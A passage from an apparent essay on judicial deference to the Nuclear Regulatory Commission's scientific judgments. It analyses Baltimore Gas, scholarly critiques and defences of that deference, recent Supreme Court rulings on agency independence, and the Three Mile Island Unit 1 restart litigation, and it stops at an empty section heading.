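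On disclosure, O'Connor mentioned the size of the record, including more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings. She gave more weight to the Commission's published explanation, in which it identified the main danger, water entering the repository, and the events that might let it in, such as faulting, a meteor strike or human intrusion. She was uneasy that somebody reading one plant's environmental statement would see only the table and have to look up the uncertainties elsewhere. But the parties had not argued that point separately, and the Commission had proposed a plain-language narrative to go with the table, though two years later it still had not adopted a final text.

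Justice O'Connor reviewed only the final rule, since all three versions contained the same assumption and the parties had agreed that the whole record could be used for each. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether Pittman's testimony, which had started the dispute, was good enough to support the 1974 rule.

O'Connor next considered the assumption's limited purpose. The Commission was not choosing a disposal method or a site. It had begun a separate "waste confidence" proceeding on whether safe disposal was likely, and Congress had just set a timetable for finding sites in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. This is a good reason not to redesign the national waste programme in a hearing about one reactor, but a weaker answer to the NRDC. It had argued since 1971 that after licensing it would be too late to consider the waste, because the reactor would already be committed to producing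 it. Gilinsky had some sympathy with this argument. He accepted the assumption for individual licences but wanted the Commission to say openly whether it should license any reactors at all, given the waste problem, instead of hiding a yes "behind a table of numbers".

O'Connor's next reason was that the zero was a single figure in a table that overstated other harms. The staff had assumed that the containers and the metal cladding around the fuel would corrode before workers sealed the repository, and that all the gases would escape. They had also overestimated the fuel a reactor uses and underestimated how well filters work. She saw nothing unreasonable in letting these overestimates of harm offset a possible underestimate of later leaks. Bazelon had allowed the Commission to weigh harms against benefits, and O'Connor thought it could equally weigh one harm against another.

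But the gases and the buried waste are different hazards. Krypton-85 loses half its radioactivity in about 11 years, while the long-lived waste stays toxic for at least 250,000. Overstating the hazard from the gases makes up for ignoring the hazard from the waste only if a serious leak is very unlikely. This reason therefore depends on the staff's prediction that a sealed repository would contain the waste.

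In the passage on the frontiers of science, O'Connor wrote that judges reviewing the zero must remember that the Commission was predicting, within its special expertise, things that science could not yet settle. They owed such a prediction more deference than a "simple" finding of fact. She cited two of the opinions in a 1980 case about benzene in the workplace and did not argue the point further. Part of the idea had appeared in a 1976 passage by Judge Tamm, which Wilkey quoted in his dissent. Tamm wrote that when a rule depends on predictions of this kind, judges "demand adequate reasons and explanations" but not the sort of findings a trial produces. O'Connor's claim was larger than Tamm's because it concerned how hard judges should press an agency, not just what the agency must supply.

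### How much the frontier passage decided

Scientific expertise probably had little bearing on this dispute. The NRDC had not challenged the Commission's view that safe storage was likely, the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it, and O'Connor observed that "no party seriously challenges it here". The parties were arguing about what an agency must do with a risk it has already admitted. That is a question about NEPA and how to organise licence decisions, which an expert in salt beds has no special ability to answer.

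O'Connor's summary supports the same conclusion. She called the zero-release assumption "a policy judgment concerning one line in a conservative Table", made for the limited purpose of individual licences. She thus repeated the points about limited purpose and overestimates, but did not mention the frontiers of science. She then applied the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test. She also examined the staff's estimates of meteors and faults and their model of contaminated water, rather than simply accepting them.

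The passage supports the result indirectly, because the argument from overestimates works only if leaks are improbable. But nobody disputed that they were, so a court giving ordinary deference could have accepted it too. If the NRDC had brought its own geologists to say that the staff's odds were wrong by a factor of a million, the passage might have decided the case. Agencies have since cited it in disputes where the science was contested, and *Baltimore Gas* offers them less support there than its wording suggests.

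### The general defence

The view has considerable merits of its own. Judges make mistakes about science, as Bazelon himself insisted. They also get only a partial view of a technical question, because the challenger chooses which risk to put before them. Judge Wilkey pointed out that if courts examined nuclear power this severely, utilities would turn to other sources of energy whose long-term effects might be even less well understood. Nobody would have asked a court to approve those effects.

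Strict judicial review also causes delay. The AEC proposed the waste rule in November 1972, and the litigation over it lasted until June 1983. A court that finds an agency's evidence too thin usually sends the agency back for more, which makes sense when more evidence exists or somebody could gather it. But no study finished in 1985 could have proved what a salt bed would do over 250,000 years, so demanding firmer proof could only have delayed the rule.

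The democratic argument for deference is that Congress authorized the Commission, not the courts, to decide how much unresolved risk to accept. Neither commissioners nor federal judges are elected, but Congress has control over commissioners that is not comparable to any it has over judges. It can question commissioners, cut their budget or rewrite their statute if it dislikes what they do.

Most important, agencies often have to decide before the evidence exists. Refusing a licence until the science is settled is also a decision and has its own drawbacks, and no one can tell from the uncertainty alone whether wrongly granting a licence or wrongly refusing one would be worse. Wilkey compared this to ordinary life, in which people drive, eat and make plans without knowing all the risks, and revise their plans as they learn more.

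This reasoning is very strong against a court that demands certainty, but weaker against Bazelon's position. In 1982 he asked only that the Commission, when licensing a reactor, give some weight to a risk it had admitted, which an agency can do with the evidence it has when it decides.

### Thin rationality review

Two Harvard law professors, Gersen and Vermeule (2016), give the fullest modern defence in *Thin Rationality Review*. They argue that judges have asked too much of agencies in the name of rationality. Agencies lack the time and information to compare the feasible options, pick the best one and explain why it is best, as the usual picture of rationality requires. An agency may therefore have a "second-order reason", which is a reason for choosing without first working out which option is best. It might use a rule of thumb because finding a better answer would not be worth the effort,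 or pick one of several assumptions because it has to pick something. Gersen and Vermeule think judges should ask only whether the agency acted on reasons, including second-order ones.

The zero-release assumption fits their account well. The Commission adopted it, without claiming to know that nothing would leak, because it needed some figure, could not defend a more exact one, and thought licensing boards would do no better.

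Gersen and Vermeule add that experts often know things they cannot easily put into words for outsiders, so an agency may have a good reason and still explain it badly to three generalist judges. Their example of judicial error is a 2011 case in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule on how shareholders may nominate company directors. The judges faulted the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to assess the rule's economic consequences properly. But those consequences depended on how companies and investors would respond to the rule and to one another, which nobody could predict with much precision.

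Under thin review, an agency still loses if it cannot justify its choice even as a response to its own ignorance. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected an immigration policy that made eligibility for relief from deportation depend on an irrelevant comparison between two parts of a statute.

Gersen and Vermeule also claim that the Supreme Court already defers to agencies in this way. They counted 64 cases since the Court's 1982 term in which it ruled on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. Agencies lost on that ground alone in five, a success rate of 92 percent. Adding three cases that agencies lost partly on that ground lowers the rate to about 88 percent. They conclude that lawyers should treat *Baltimore Gas* as the typical case and the stricter *State Farm* decision of the same term as the exception.

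The main objection is that the number of cases agencies win is a poor measure of how strict the judges were. Agencies that expect a strict court prepare better cases, and then win. The Solicitor General also decides which of an agency's defeats to take to the Supreme Court, and can leave out the weak cases. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge the problem but think the effect is probably small. They rely on a survey by the legal scholar David Zaring, who found that agencies win about 70 percent of their cases in court whichever standard the judges apply. They argue that if judges were stricter under the standards meant to be strict, agencies should lose more often under them.

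That reply is not very persuasive. We would also expect a steady success rate if agencies took more care under a strict standard and less under a lenient one. In addition, few of the 64 cases can have involved predictions like those about buried waste. Health and Human Services was the department with the most cases, 14, and only six concerned the Environmental Protection Agency. The count shows that the Supreme Court seldom calls an agency arbitrary, but not that judges trust agencies more as the science becomes less certain.

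Their advice to judges does not depend on the count, but it is hard to apply because a judge can't tell an expert with a good reason he can't express from one with no reason. Gersen and Vermeule still want agencies to explain themselves, but they want judges to allow for the burden of explaining. It is hard to say in general how large that allowance should be. *Baltimore Gas* does not help much with this, because the Commission had given its reasons at length.

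### The view since *Seven County*

The Supreme Court restated the case for deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling the railway would encourage, or at the refining of the oil far away. The Supreme Court reversed, and all eight justices who took part agreed on the result.

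Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that judges in NEPA cases must give agencies substantial deference. The agency decides how much to study, and in how much detail, within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He also held that the Board did not have to study the effects of other projects separate in time or place, such as future oil wells. A flaw in an environmental statement, he wrote, does not necessarily justify cancelling the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. He said he was responding to judges who, in his view, had turned a modest duty to study the environment into a means of delaying construction for years.

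Kavanaugh cited *Baltimore Gas* for the rule that judges must be "most deferential". O'Connor had written about predictions that science could not settle, but Kavanaugh extended the rule to an agency's judgments about which effects are significant and which alternatives are feasible, even though those judgments can be quite ordinary. He did not apply it to questions about what a statute means, which judges decide for themselves.

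Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what other people might do with the oil it carried. An agency need not study harms it could not lawfully act on. The NRC could not use that reasoning to ignore nuclear waste, because it licenses the reactors that produce the waste.

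For people who oppose a reactor, Kavanaugh's remarks about remedies may matter as much as his remarks about deference. Opponents who show that the NRC left a risk out of its environmental statement may also have to give judges reason to think that the NRC would have refused the licence because of it. Gilinsky's 1979 comment suggests how hard that would have been for the waste table. But these rules come from NEPA and do not govern a claim that a plant fails to provide adequate protection under the Atomic Energy Act. Judges review that claim under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test, where the NRC can still cite O'Connor's passage about the frontiers of science.

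## The case for closer review of scientific reasoning

Critics attacked O'Connor's passage on the frontiers of science as soon as it appeared. Donald Stever wrote in 1983 that the justices had taken a "no look" approach to the NRC. Joel Yellin, in *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government*, objected the same year to what he called "super-deferential" review. Elliott (2021) makes their case most fully in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*. E. Donald Elliott clerked for Bazelon, whose rulings on nuclear waste the justices twice reversed, and later served as the EPA's general counsel. He nonetheless accepts that the result in *Baltimore Gas* may have been right. He is also closer to Leventhal than to Bazelon in wanting judges to examine the scientific record, which Bazelon thought they couldn't do reliably.

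### Elliott's argument

Elliott first argues that O'Connor didn't need the passage, because the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test already gives agencies plenty of room. The parties had not briefed or argued for a special standard, and no court has since explained how being "most deferential" differs from ordinary deference. Three years earlier, in the benzene case, Justice Stevens had written that an agency working at the frontiers of scientific knowledge should get "some leeway", so long as reputable scientific thought supported its findings. O'Connor cited that part of his opinion, which suggests that she thought she was restating the law. Elliott suspects that she was instead rebuking Bazelon, who had long told judges to leave science to the agencies and then struck down the waste table anyway, but he offers little evidence for this. His claim that the passage was unnecessary is better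 supported. However, an unnecessary remark may still be correct, so he needs other arguments to show that it was a mistake.

One objection to the passage in *Baltimore Gas* that calls for deference at the frontiers of science is that nobody can say where the frontier lies. Judges have cited the passage in cases about water permits, state plans for clean air and, in *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008), a widow's claim for compensation. Her husband had died of cancer after exposure to radiation at a Department of Energy site, and the legal test was whether the radiation had more likely than not caused it. A computer program's estimate went against her. The department refused to consider that his cancer was extremely rare, which might mean that little else could explain it. According to Elliott, the court cited *Baltimore Gas* and ruled for the department without discussing the cancer's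 rarity.

The department may have had a good answer. The relevant measure is the share of a cancer's cases that radiation causes, and rarity alone doesn't determine that share, because radiation might cause a rare cancer just as rarely. But a judge could have checked in a paragraph or two whether the program accounted for this possibility.

Elliott goes too far when he adds that the waste dispute was mainly about engineering and so wasn't at the frontier of science either. Nobody has ever built anything that had to work for 250,000 years. Still, if he and a unanimous Supreme Court disagree about whether buried waste was at the frontier, other judges will struggle to apply the phrase.

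Elliott's most important argument is that agencies have more room to make policy choices when the science is uncertain. Settled science rules out many of the options an agency might prefer. Without it, officials have to choose assumptions, partly by deciding which mistakes they would rather make. In the benzene case, for example, Stevens said the workplace safety agency could interpret the evidence on cancer cautiously, at the risk of protecting workers too much. A chemist has no special ability to say how much overprotection is justified. Elliott concludes that judges should press an agency hardest at the frontier of science, which is the opposite of the usual rule. He also wants agencies to record their scientific premises so that later officials can revisit them when the science changes.

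Elliott's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Congress gave agencies policy choices as well as scientific ones, and judges normally defer on both. An agency can't defend a decision that is mostly policy by citing its scientists, but it can still cite the power Congress gave it. Elliott does show that agencies should have to say which parts of a decision are science and which are policy. Judge Wilkey had proposed something similar in his 1982 dissent, offering more deference to agencies that disclosed their assumptions.

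### Policy presented as science

If judges look less closely at science than at anything else, an official who wants a particular result for political or economic reasons has an incentive to describe it as a scientific finding. Law professor Wendy Wagner named this practice in a 1995 article, *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*. Emily Hammond Meazell connected it to *Baltimore Gas* in the Michigan Law Review in 2011. In a passage that Elliott quotes, she predicted that agencies would stress the scientific side of their decisions and fail to identify the policy choices "filling the scientific gaps".

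Judges can rarely tell when an agency's stated scientific reasons aren't its real ones. Under the *Morgan* rule, they review the agency's published reasons and don't ask what its officials thought. If every scientist at an agency rejected a conclusion and the political appointees adopted it anyway, a court might never find out, and would then defer to the agency's scientific expertise.

Elliott, who was at the EPA between 1989 and 1991, says the lawyer who wrote the published reasons for a decision was almost never in the room when the head of the agency made it. He quotes Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s and called its published opinions on airline routes works of fiction. In December 2007 the head of the EPA, Stephen Johnson, refused California permission to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars and explained his reasons to the press that day. When the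 state sued, the EPA argued that those reasons didn't count, and more than two months later it published 48 pages of other reasons.

These stories show how easily an agency can hide its reasons, but not that *Baltimore Gas* made the practice more common. Kahn was describing decisions made before 1983 that had nothing to do with science, so officials evidently invent reasons under ordinary review too. Elliott's proposed remedy would help either way. If an agency claims extra deference for a conclusion that its own scientists opposed, he would treat the claim as bad faith and let the court ask what the scientists thought. But scientists might write less frankly if they expected judges to read their internal objections.

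Meazell argued that, besides finding agencies' errors, judges can make technical disputes understandable to Congress and the public. She thought their lack of technical training helps, because a generalist who works through a dispute has to translate it into plain language. If an opinion explains what the NRC's staff assumed about salt beds, a senator can disagree with the assumption. A judge who defers without reading the record provides no translation. The translation has to be accurate, however, and even a careful court can get a simple fact wrong, as Bazelon did when he wrote that the board never questioned Pittman.

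### *State Farm*

On 24 June 1983, eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court gave the critics a better precedent in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The government's road safety agency had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. In 1981, under a new president, it cancelled the order. Most carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could detach, and the agency doubted that enough drivers would leave them attached. All nine justices called the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five of them also rejected its reasoning about the belts. Justice White wrote that an agency couldn't justify a decision merely by saying the facts were uncertain.

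Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, sees *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas* as consistent. Judges look hard at whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself, as *State Farm* requires, but let the agency decide how to interpret incomplete data and which experts to believe, as *Baltimore Gas* requires. This explains both results well. The NRC had listed the ways a repository might fail and said why it thought them unlikely, while the road safety agency had ignored an obvious alternative.

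The distinction is harder to apply when a challenger says that the agency left out a scientific factor, as the widow in *Hayward* did. Ignoring a relevant factor is a typical *State Farm* error, but this factor was statistical, so the court could treat the issue as scientific and not examine it further. The outcome depends largely on which precedent a judge considers first.

Adler supports strong deference in ordinary cases but argues that courts should not give that deference when an agency restricts a constitutional right, as governments did when they limited religious services during the Covid-19 pandemic. A dispute over a reactor licence would seldom involve such a restriction.

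Some evidence suggests that the extra deference has weakened in practice. Andrew Siegel surveyed the early cases in 1987 and found that courts reviewed nuclear regulators especially lightly. Meazell found that courts were extremely deferential in the first years after *Baltimore Gas* and then seemed to become "more measured", though they kept citing the case. Elliott agrees that the extra deference has faded and writes "Good riddance." Gersen and Vermeule disagree, but they counted Supreme Court decisions, and Adler doubts that their conclusion holds for the courts of appeals, where most of these cases end.

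### Whether deference changes results

If the passage mattered, agencies should have won more often because of it. Schroeder and Glicksman (2001), in *Chevron, State Farm, and EPA in the Courts of Appeals*, counted the EPA's wins in two periods. The agency won 48 of 80 decisions (60 percent) in 1986 and 1987, and 227 of 336 (about 68 percent) between January 1991 and August 1999. Between the two periods, the share of cases in which judges reversed the agency fell from 35 to 21 percent, while the share in which they only sent the decision back rose from 5 to 12 percent. Chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 80 tries.

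The EPA did worse in challenges to general rules. Courts fully upheld it in only 53 percent of the 111 such challenges in the 1990s. Another researcher, who studied only the D.C. Circuit from 1993 to 2000, found a success rate of 33 percent in 69 cases and accused the agency of disregarding the law. Schroeder and Glicksman answered that people mostly sue over decisions they think are wrong, so court cases make an agency look worse than it is. They checked 75 of the EPA's most important rules, including those that nobody had challenged. The EPA had interpreted its statutes 132 times in those rules, and courts found eight of the interpretations, or 6 percent, to be mistaken.

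None of this evidence isolates the effect of *Baltimore Gas*. The eight mistakes concerned the meaning of statutes, not science. The authors thought the EPA's improvement might reflect *Chevron*, a 1984 decision requiring judges to defer to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. Their earlier sample also begins three years after the *Baltimore Gas* decision, so it can't show what changed in 1983. A useful study would compare challenges to an agency's science with other challenges to the same agency, before and after June 1983. Elliott relies on individual cases and cites no such comparison, so his claim that the passage changed outcomes is plausible but unproven.

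### An expert and independent agency?

O'Connor based her passage on the Commission's "special expertise". Yellin doubted that expertise was enough and thought experts like the AEC's needed an independent check. He pointed out that the AEC had first-rate scientists and engineers, but that people strongly committed to nuclear power dominated its decisions, and outsiders could not review those decisions effectively. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, official inquiries found that the system the AEC had built was weak in operator training and manufacturing quality control.

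Congress tried to protect the NRC from another kind of pressure by making it independent of the White House. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, and by statute the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Much of that protection disappeared in 2025 and 2026. Early in 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed another order, to reform the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors, called for a wholesale revision of the Commission's rules, and cut the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. Trump also directed the Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even a small dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer. On 13 June he removed Christopher Hanson,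 a Democrat who had chaired the Commission under President Biden. Hanson said he was given no cause.

A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that the president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent that courts had at first applied broadly to multimember boards like the NRC. According to Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?*, the justices said that they weren't deciding "the fate of officials not before us", and on the same day they let a governor of the Federal Reserve stay in office while she fought her removal. But the NRC's statute lists the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's, and the NRC, like the FTC, makes and enforces binding rules. The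 National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as covering NRC commissioners "by extension", which seems right. It also observes that a president can now enforce White House review by dismissing anyone who refuses it. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics warned the president could use the ruling against the NRC.

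The government has a serious case for political control. Voters elect the president, and they can hold him responsible for an agency only if he can dismiss the people who run it. Chief Justice Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that the Constitution puts executive power in one person for that reason. He also denied that protecting commissioners from the president frees them to follow the evidence, since it often leaves them more dependent on Congress. On nuclear power, the May order gave the more specific justification that the NRC had guarded against very remote risks without properly considering what the country lost by having less electricity. How much risk to accept for how much electricity is partly a political question, and commissioners with protected jobs have no better claim to answer it than an elected president.

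Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that dozens of commissions would probably become "purely executive agencies", as quoted in TV Technology's *Supreme Court Rules Trump Can Fire FTC Commissioner Without Cause*. Eleven former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had told the Court that the agency's structure let engineering and economics guide its decisions instead of party politics, Mondaq reports.

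*Slaughter* does not directly undermine *Baltimore Gas*. Presidents could always dismiss the head of the EPA at will, yet courts gave the agency the same extra deference in air pollution cases in the 1980s. The NRC's engineers also know as much about reactors as they did before. But the ruling makes it harder to treat a decision by the commissioners as the judgment of those engineers. If the Commission abandoned the linear no-threshold model and called the change a scientific finding, it might have good evidence, but its members would also know that the president had asked for a review of the model and could dismiss them. The *Morgan* rule would normally stop a court from asking which of these influenced their decision. The court would therefore have less reason to defer to the change as science, though it could fairly defer to it as a policy choice by accountable officials.

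### How defenders reply

People who favour deference can accept much of this. Elliott says that judges should check whether an agency considered the issue in depth, explained its reasoning, had some support in existing science, and documented its basis. The NRC had done most of that by 1983, and O'Connor examined how. Defenders of deference can therefore reject *Hayward* and keep *Baltimore Gas* for cases where the agency has passed those checks but competent experts still disagree. Someone has to choose between the experts in those cases, and a judge who picked the other side's expert would only be guessing.

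Justice Kagan defended *Chevron* on the ground that "agencies know things that courts do not." The Court has since overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), but her point applies better to science than to the meaning of statutes, which judges do know about. Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law*, reply that an agency's experts can close the gap, because they already have to explain a rule to political appointees and White House reviewers before it comes out and could explain it to judges too. But an appointee can question the staff for months, while a judge gets written briefs from two opponents and perhaps an hour of argument. Even Fitzhenry and Canaparo don't want judges to replace an agency's conclusion with their own when the question is purely factual.

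Strict review may also discourage agencies from acting. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied the road safety agency that lost *State Farm* and concluded that a series of court defeats had pushed it from writing safety rules towards ordering recalls. Unlike a rule, which can prevent a defect, a recall deals with it only after the cars are on the road. Schroeder and Glicksman found no such retreat at the EPA, which issued more rules in the 1990s than in the 1980s, but they note that Congress often required the EPA to make rules.

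Elliott wants judges to be "particularly skeptical" when an agency acts before the science has settled. This is the proposal for closer review that defenders of deference can best answer. Such skepticism would help the opponents in a reactor case, where the agency's action is to grant a licence, but in *Ethyl* it would have helped the makers of leaded petrol, because the action was a limit on lead. If judges demand more from an agency when the evidence is thinner, new dangers will be the hardest to regulate, because the evidence about them is nearly always thin at first.

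## The Three Mile Island restart

The Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors of similar design. On 28 March 1979 part of the core of Unit 2 melted. The accident did not damage Unit 1, which was already shut down for refuelling, but the NRC kept it closed for six years. People living nearby argued that the NRC had to consider the mental harm a restart would do them, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Only the second case, the Third Circuit's *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985), was mainly about how far judges should trust the regulator. In that case, opponents argued that the NRC should have held hearings on the faking of safety tests at Unit 2.

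### Why Unit 1 stayed shut

On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, to keep Unit 1 shut until after a public hearing. The agency said it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company could run the reactor safely. A licence holder can normally contest such an order before it takes effect, but the NRC made this one effective immediately.

The two reactors shared an operator and some facilities. In August the NRC asked a licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists to decide which changes in equipment, training and organisation would make Unit 1 safe. The board also had to consider whether the company could run one reactor while cleaning up the other, and whether the accident had exposed failings in its managers. The NRC expected 60 days of hearings and a decision within eleven months. The hearings took far longer, partly because evidence of misconduct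 kept emerging. In the meantime the company found extensive corrosion at Unit 1 and expected it to delay a restart by six to twelve months.

### The residents' claim

People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), a group made up mostly of neighbours of the plant, asked the NRC to consider two kinds of harm from a restart. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), PANE said the accident had left residents with intense anxiety and physical complaints such as rashes, worsened ulcers and muscle problems, and that a restart would aggravate these and stop people from recovering. PANE also said a restart would damage the surrounding towns, because residents no longer trusted local institutions to cope in a crisis and the area's reputation would put off newcomers and businesses. A presidential commission had given the first claim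 some support in October 1979, when it reported that the accident's major health effect appeared to be on the mental health of local people and the plant's workers.

The licensing board thought the NRC could and should consider the distress under NEPA, though probably not under the Atomic Energy Act. In December 1980 the commissioners split two to two, which was enough to keep the issue out of the hearings. Each gave different reasons. Joseph Hendrie wrote that Congress had chosen nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". John Ahearne thought the NRC was free to consider the fears but could best relieve them by making sure the plant was safe. On the other side, Peter Bradford pointed out that no other agency had authority to act on stress caused by the restart. A fifth commissioner, Nunzio Palladino, joined the following year and voted to exclude the issue without giving a reason.

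The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for PANE in 1982. Judge Wright reasoned that NEPA protects human health, which includes psychological health. When the NRC objected that distress is hard to measure, he replied that the statute expressly tells agencies to find ways of considering values not yet quantified. The NRC also cited cases in which neighbours had failed to use NEPA against jails, job-training centres and low-cost housing. Wright distinguished those cases because none involved a possible nuclear disaster. He ordered the NRC only to study the psychological effects and decide whether they were serious enough to require a full environmental impact statement.

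Judge Wilkey, who had dissented in the waste case less than three weeks earlier, dissented again on NEPA. Wright accused him of treating PANE's claim as one about "mere 'anxieties'" when PANE was alleging illness that doctors could diagnose. But a majority agreed with Wilkey that the Atomic Energy Act did not require the NRC to consider the residents' distress. Nobody appealed that part of the decision.

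### The Supreme Court's causal test

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the NEPA ruling in April 1983. Justice Rehnquist accepted that NEPA can cover psychological health, as all the parties had agreed. But he thought Wright's argument left out a requirement. NEPA is about changes to the physical environment, so an agency has to study a harm only if there is "a reasonably close causal relationship" between such a change and the harm. He compared this to proximate cause, the rule in injury law that people are not liable for every remote consequence of their actions.

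Rehnquist then applied the test to the restart. The NRC had considered that running Unit 1 would release low-level radiation, warm the Susquehanna River and make Harrisburg foggier. It had also considered what would happen in various accidents. PANE argued that the restart would create a risk of an accident, and that residents' perception of this risk would make them ill. Rehnquist wrote that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world", and that this extra link in the causal chain put the illness beyond NEPA's reach. Otherwise, he suggested, the NRC might have to study the anxiety of residents' relatives in other parts of the country.

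It made no difference to him how severe the illness was, or that a real accident had caused the original fear. He also gave practical reasons. Agencies would have to acquire psychiatric expertise they did not otherwise need, drawing resources away from protecting the physical environment. They would also struggle to distinguish people made ill by the danger from people distressed because they disliked the government's decision. He wrote that disagreements of that kind belong in politics.

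Oddly, the NRC studies the deaths that might follow an accident, even one that will probably never happen, but under this rule it need not study an illness that the restart itself would probably cause. The comparison with distant relatives does little to justify this, since PANE's members lived beside the plant and an agency could set a distance limit. Rehnquist's practical argument is better. PANE said that standard tests could diagnose post-traumatic neurosis, but such a test can't show whether a person is ill because of fear of a meltdown or anger at the NRC.

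Justice Brennan joined the opinion but stressed that it was narrow. NEPA could still cover psychological injury caused by the direct impact of a physical change on people's senses. PANE lost because its members' injury came from perceiving a risk.

### Why this was not deference

Rehnquist decided for himself what NEPA covers, though PANE's members might well have seen the ruling as another case of judges trusting the agency, because it let the NRC ignore a harm. He did not rely on the NRC's interpretation of the statute, and he could hardly have done so, because the commissioners who voted against PANE had never agreed on one. He also did not accept any NRC finding about the residents' health, and he said he was not suggesting that the damage they feared was impossible.

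The distinction matters because, if the Court had deferred to an NRC finding that few residents would fall ill, PANE could have returned with better medical evidence. Under the rule the Court adopted, such evidence would not help, and only Congress could change the result. If Rehnquist had read NEPA as covering the illness, the NRC's expertise in reactors would not have excused it from studying the problem.

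Part of his opinion does resemble the argument for deference. He worried about agencies' limited time and money, and cited *Vermont Yankee* in support. But he used that concern to work out what Congress had meant, not to decide whether the NRC had judged a risk correctly.

### The hearings and the exam cheating

On 29 May 1985, the NRC allowed Unit 1 to restart. Three Mile Island Alert, a local group, challenged the decision together with Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local couple, Norman and Marjorie Aamodt.

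The licensing board sat for 155 days, and the record ran to more than 100,000 pages, about a third of them transcripts of testimony and argument. All participants could cross-examine witnesses, which the opponents of the waste rule had wanted but never got. The board approved the restart in stages, subject to conditions on equipment, training and management. The conditions eventually numbered 155, and the NRC's staff certified on 9 May 1985 that the company had met them all.

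The opponents worried more about whether the people running the plant were honest than about the equipment. In the summer of 1981, shortly before the licensing board's first decision, the NRC's staff reported that it was investigating claims that senior operators had cheated on their licensing exams. The board reopened its hearings that October and appointed a special master, an official who takes evidence on a tribunal's behalf. He questioned the operators under an order that kept them apart. In July 1982 the board added five conditions and left its approval in place. The NRC's appeal board wanted to know whether the cheating showed that the company's training was poor, so the licensing board held more hearings. It approved the restart again in May 1985, after making the company assess how operators performed on the job.

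### The falsified leak tests

None of the 155 days dealt with a more serious charge, that operators at Unit 2 had faked safety tests before the accident. Every 72 hours they had to measure how much water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. If it leaked more than one gallon a minute, they had to put the reactor on standby within hours and then shut it down.

Harold Hartman, an operator at Unit 2, told the NRC's staff in May 1979 that for months before the accident, operators had struggled to get a passing result on the reactor's leakage test. He said that they repeated the test until they got an acceptable result, secretly added water or hydrogen to distort the reading, and threw away failing results. The federal prosecutor later said he could have proved that supervisors knew. He also said that an NRC inspector had discovered the practice in October 1978 and warned the company,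 which changed nothing and sent the NRC false memoranda about its procedures. The NRC's staff found that leakage had been above the limit from 22 March 1979 until the accident six days later, so the reactor should not have been running that day.

The NRC began investigating Hartman's charges only after he repeated them on television in March 1980. It stopped about a month later, when the Justice Department took over, and the NRC's staff discouraged the other parties from raising the matter at the restart hearings. The licensing board therefore approved the company's management in August 1981 "subject to" the outcome of the criminal case.

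That outcome came in February 1984, when Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge, failing to maintain an adequate leak test, and did not contest six others. Prosecutors dropped the remaining four. The prosecutor told the court that the evidence did not indicate that the directors or officers of GPU Nuclear, the company that by then ran the plant, had taken part in the falsification or known of it.

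### The test for reopening a record

The appeal board had ordered hearings on the leak tests in August 1983 because it thought nobody could judge the company's managers without those hearings. In February 1985 the commissioners overruled it, three to two. They applied the NRC's usual test for reopening a closed record, which depends on whether the request came in time, whether the evidence raises a significant safety issue, and whether it might have changed the result. The test is meant to let cases end even though new evidence nearly always turns up in long ones.

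The commissioners treated the request as timely, since the NRC's own staff had helped to delay it, but rejected it because they thought the falsification no longer mattered to safety. GPU Nuclear had replaced Metropolitan Edison as operator in 1982. Of its 435 key employees, 235 had arrived since the accident and another 100 had never worked for Metropolitan Edison. It had 55 training staff, compared with 7 under the old operator. The commissioners also barred Unit 2's former operators and several of its managers from responsible jobs at Unit 1 without special permission. They opened a separate proceeding to consider whether to discipline anybody.

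Three men who had been connected with Unit 2 remained. Michael Ross managed operations at Unit 1 and had also held a licence for Unit 2. The NRC's investigators concluded that he had spent only the minimum time at Unit 2 needed to keep that licence and had not been involved. William Kuhns and Herman Dieckamp ran the parent company. The commissioners thought such senior executives were unlikely to know about routine tests, and they relied on the prosecutor's statement, which named both men.

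### Why the court upheld the refusal

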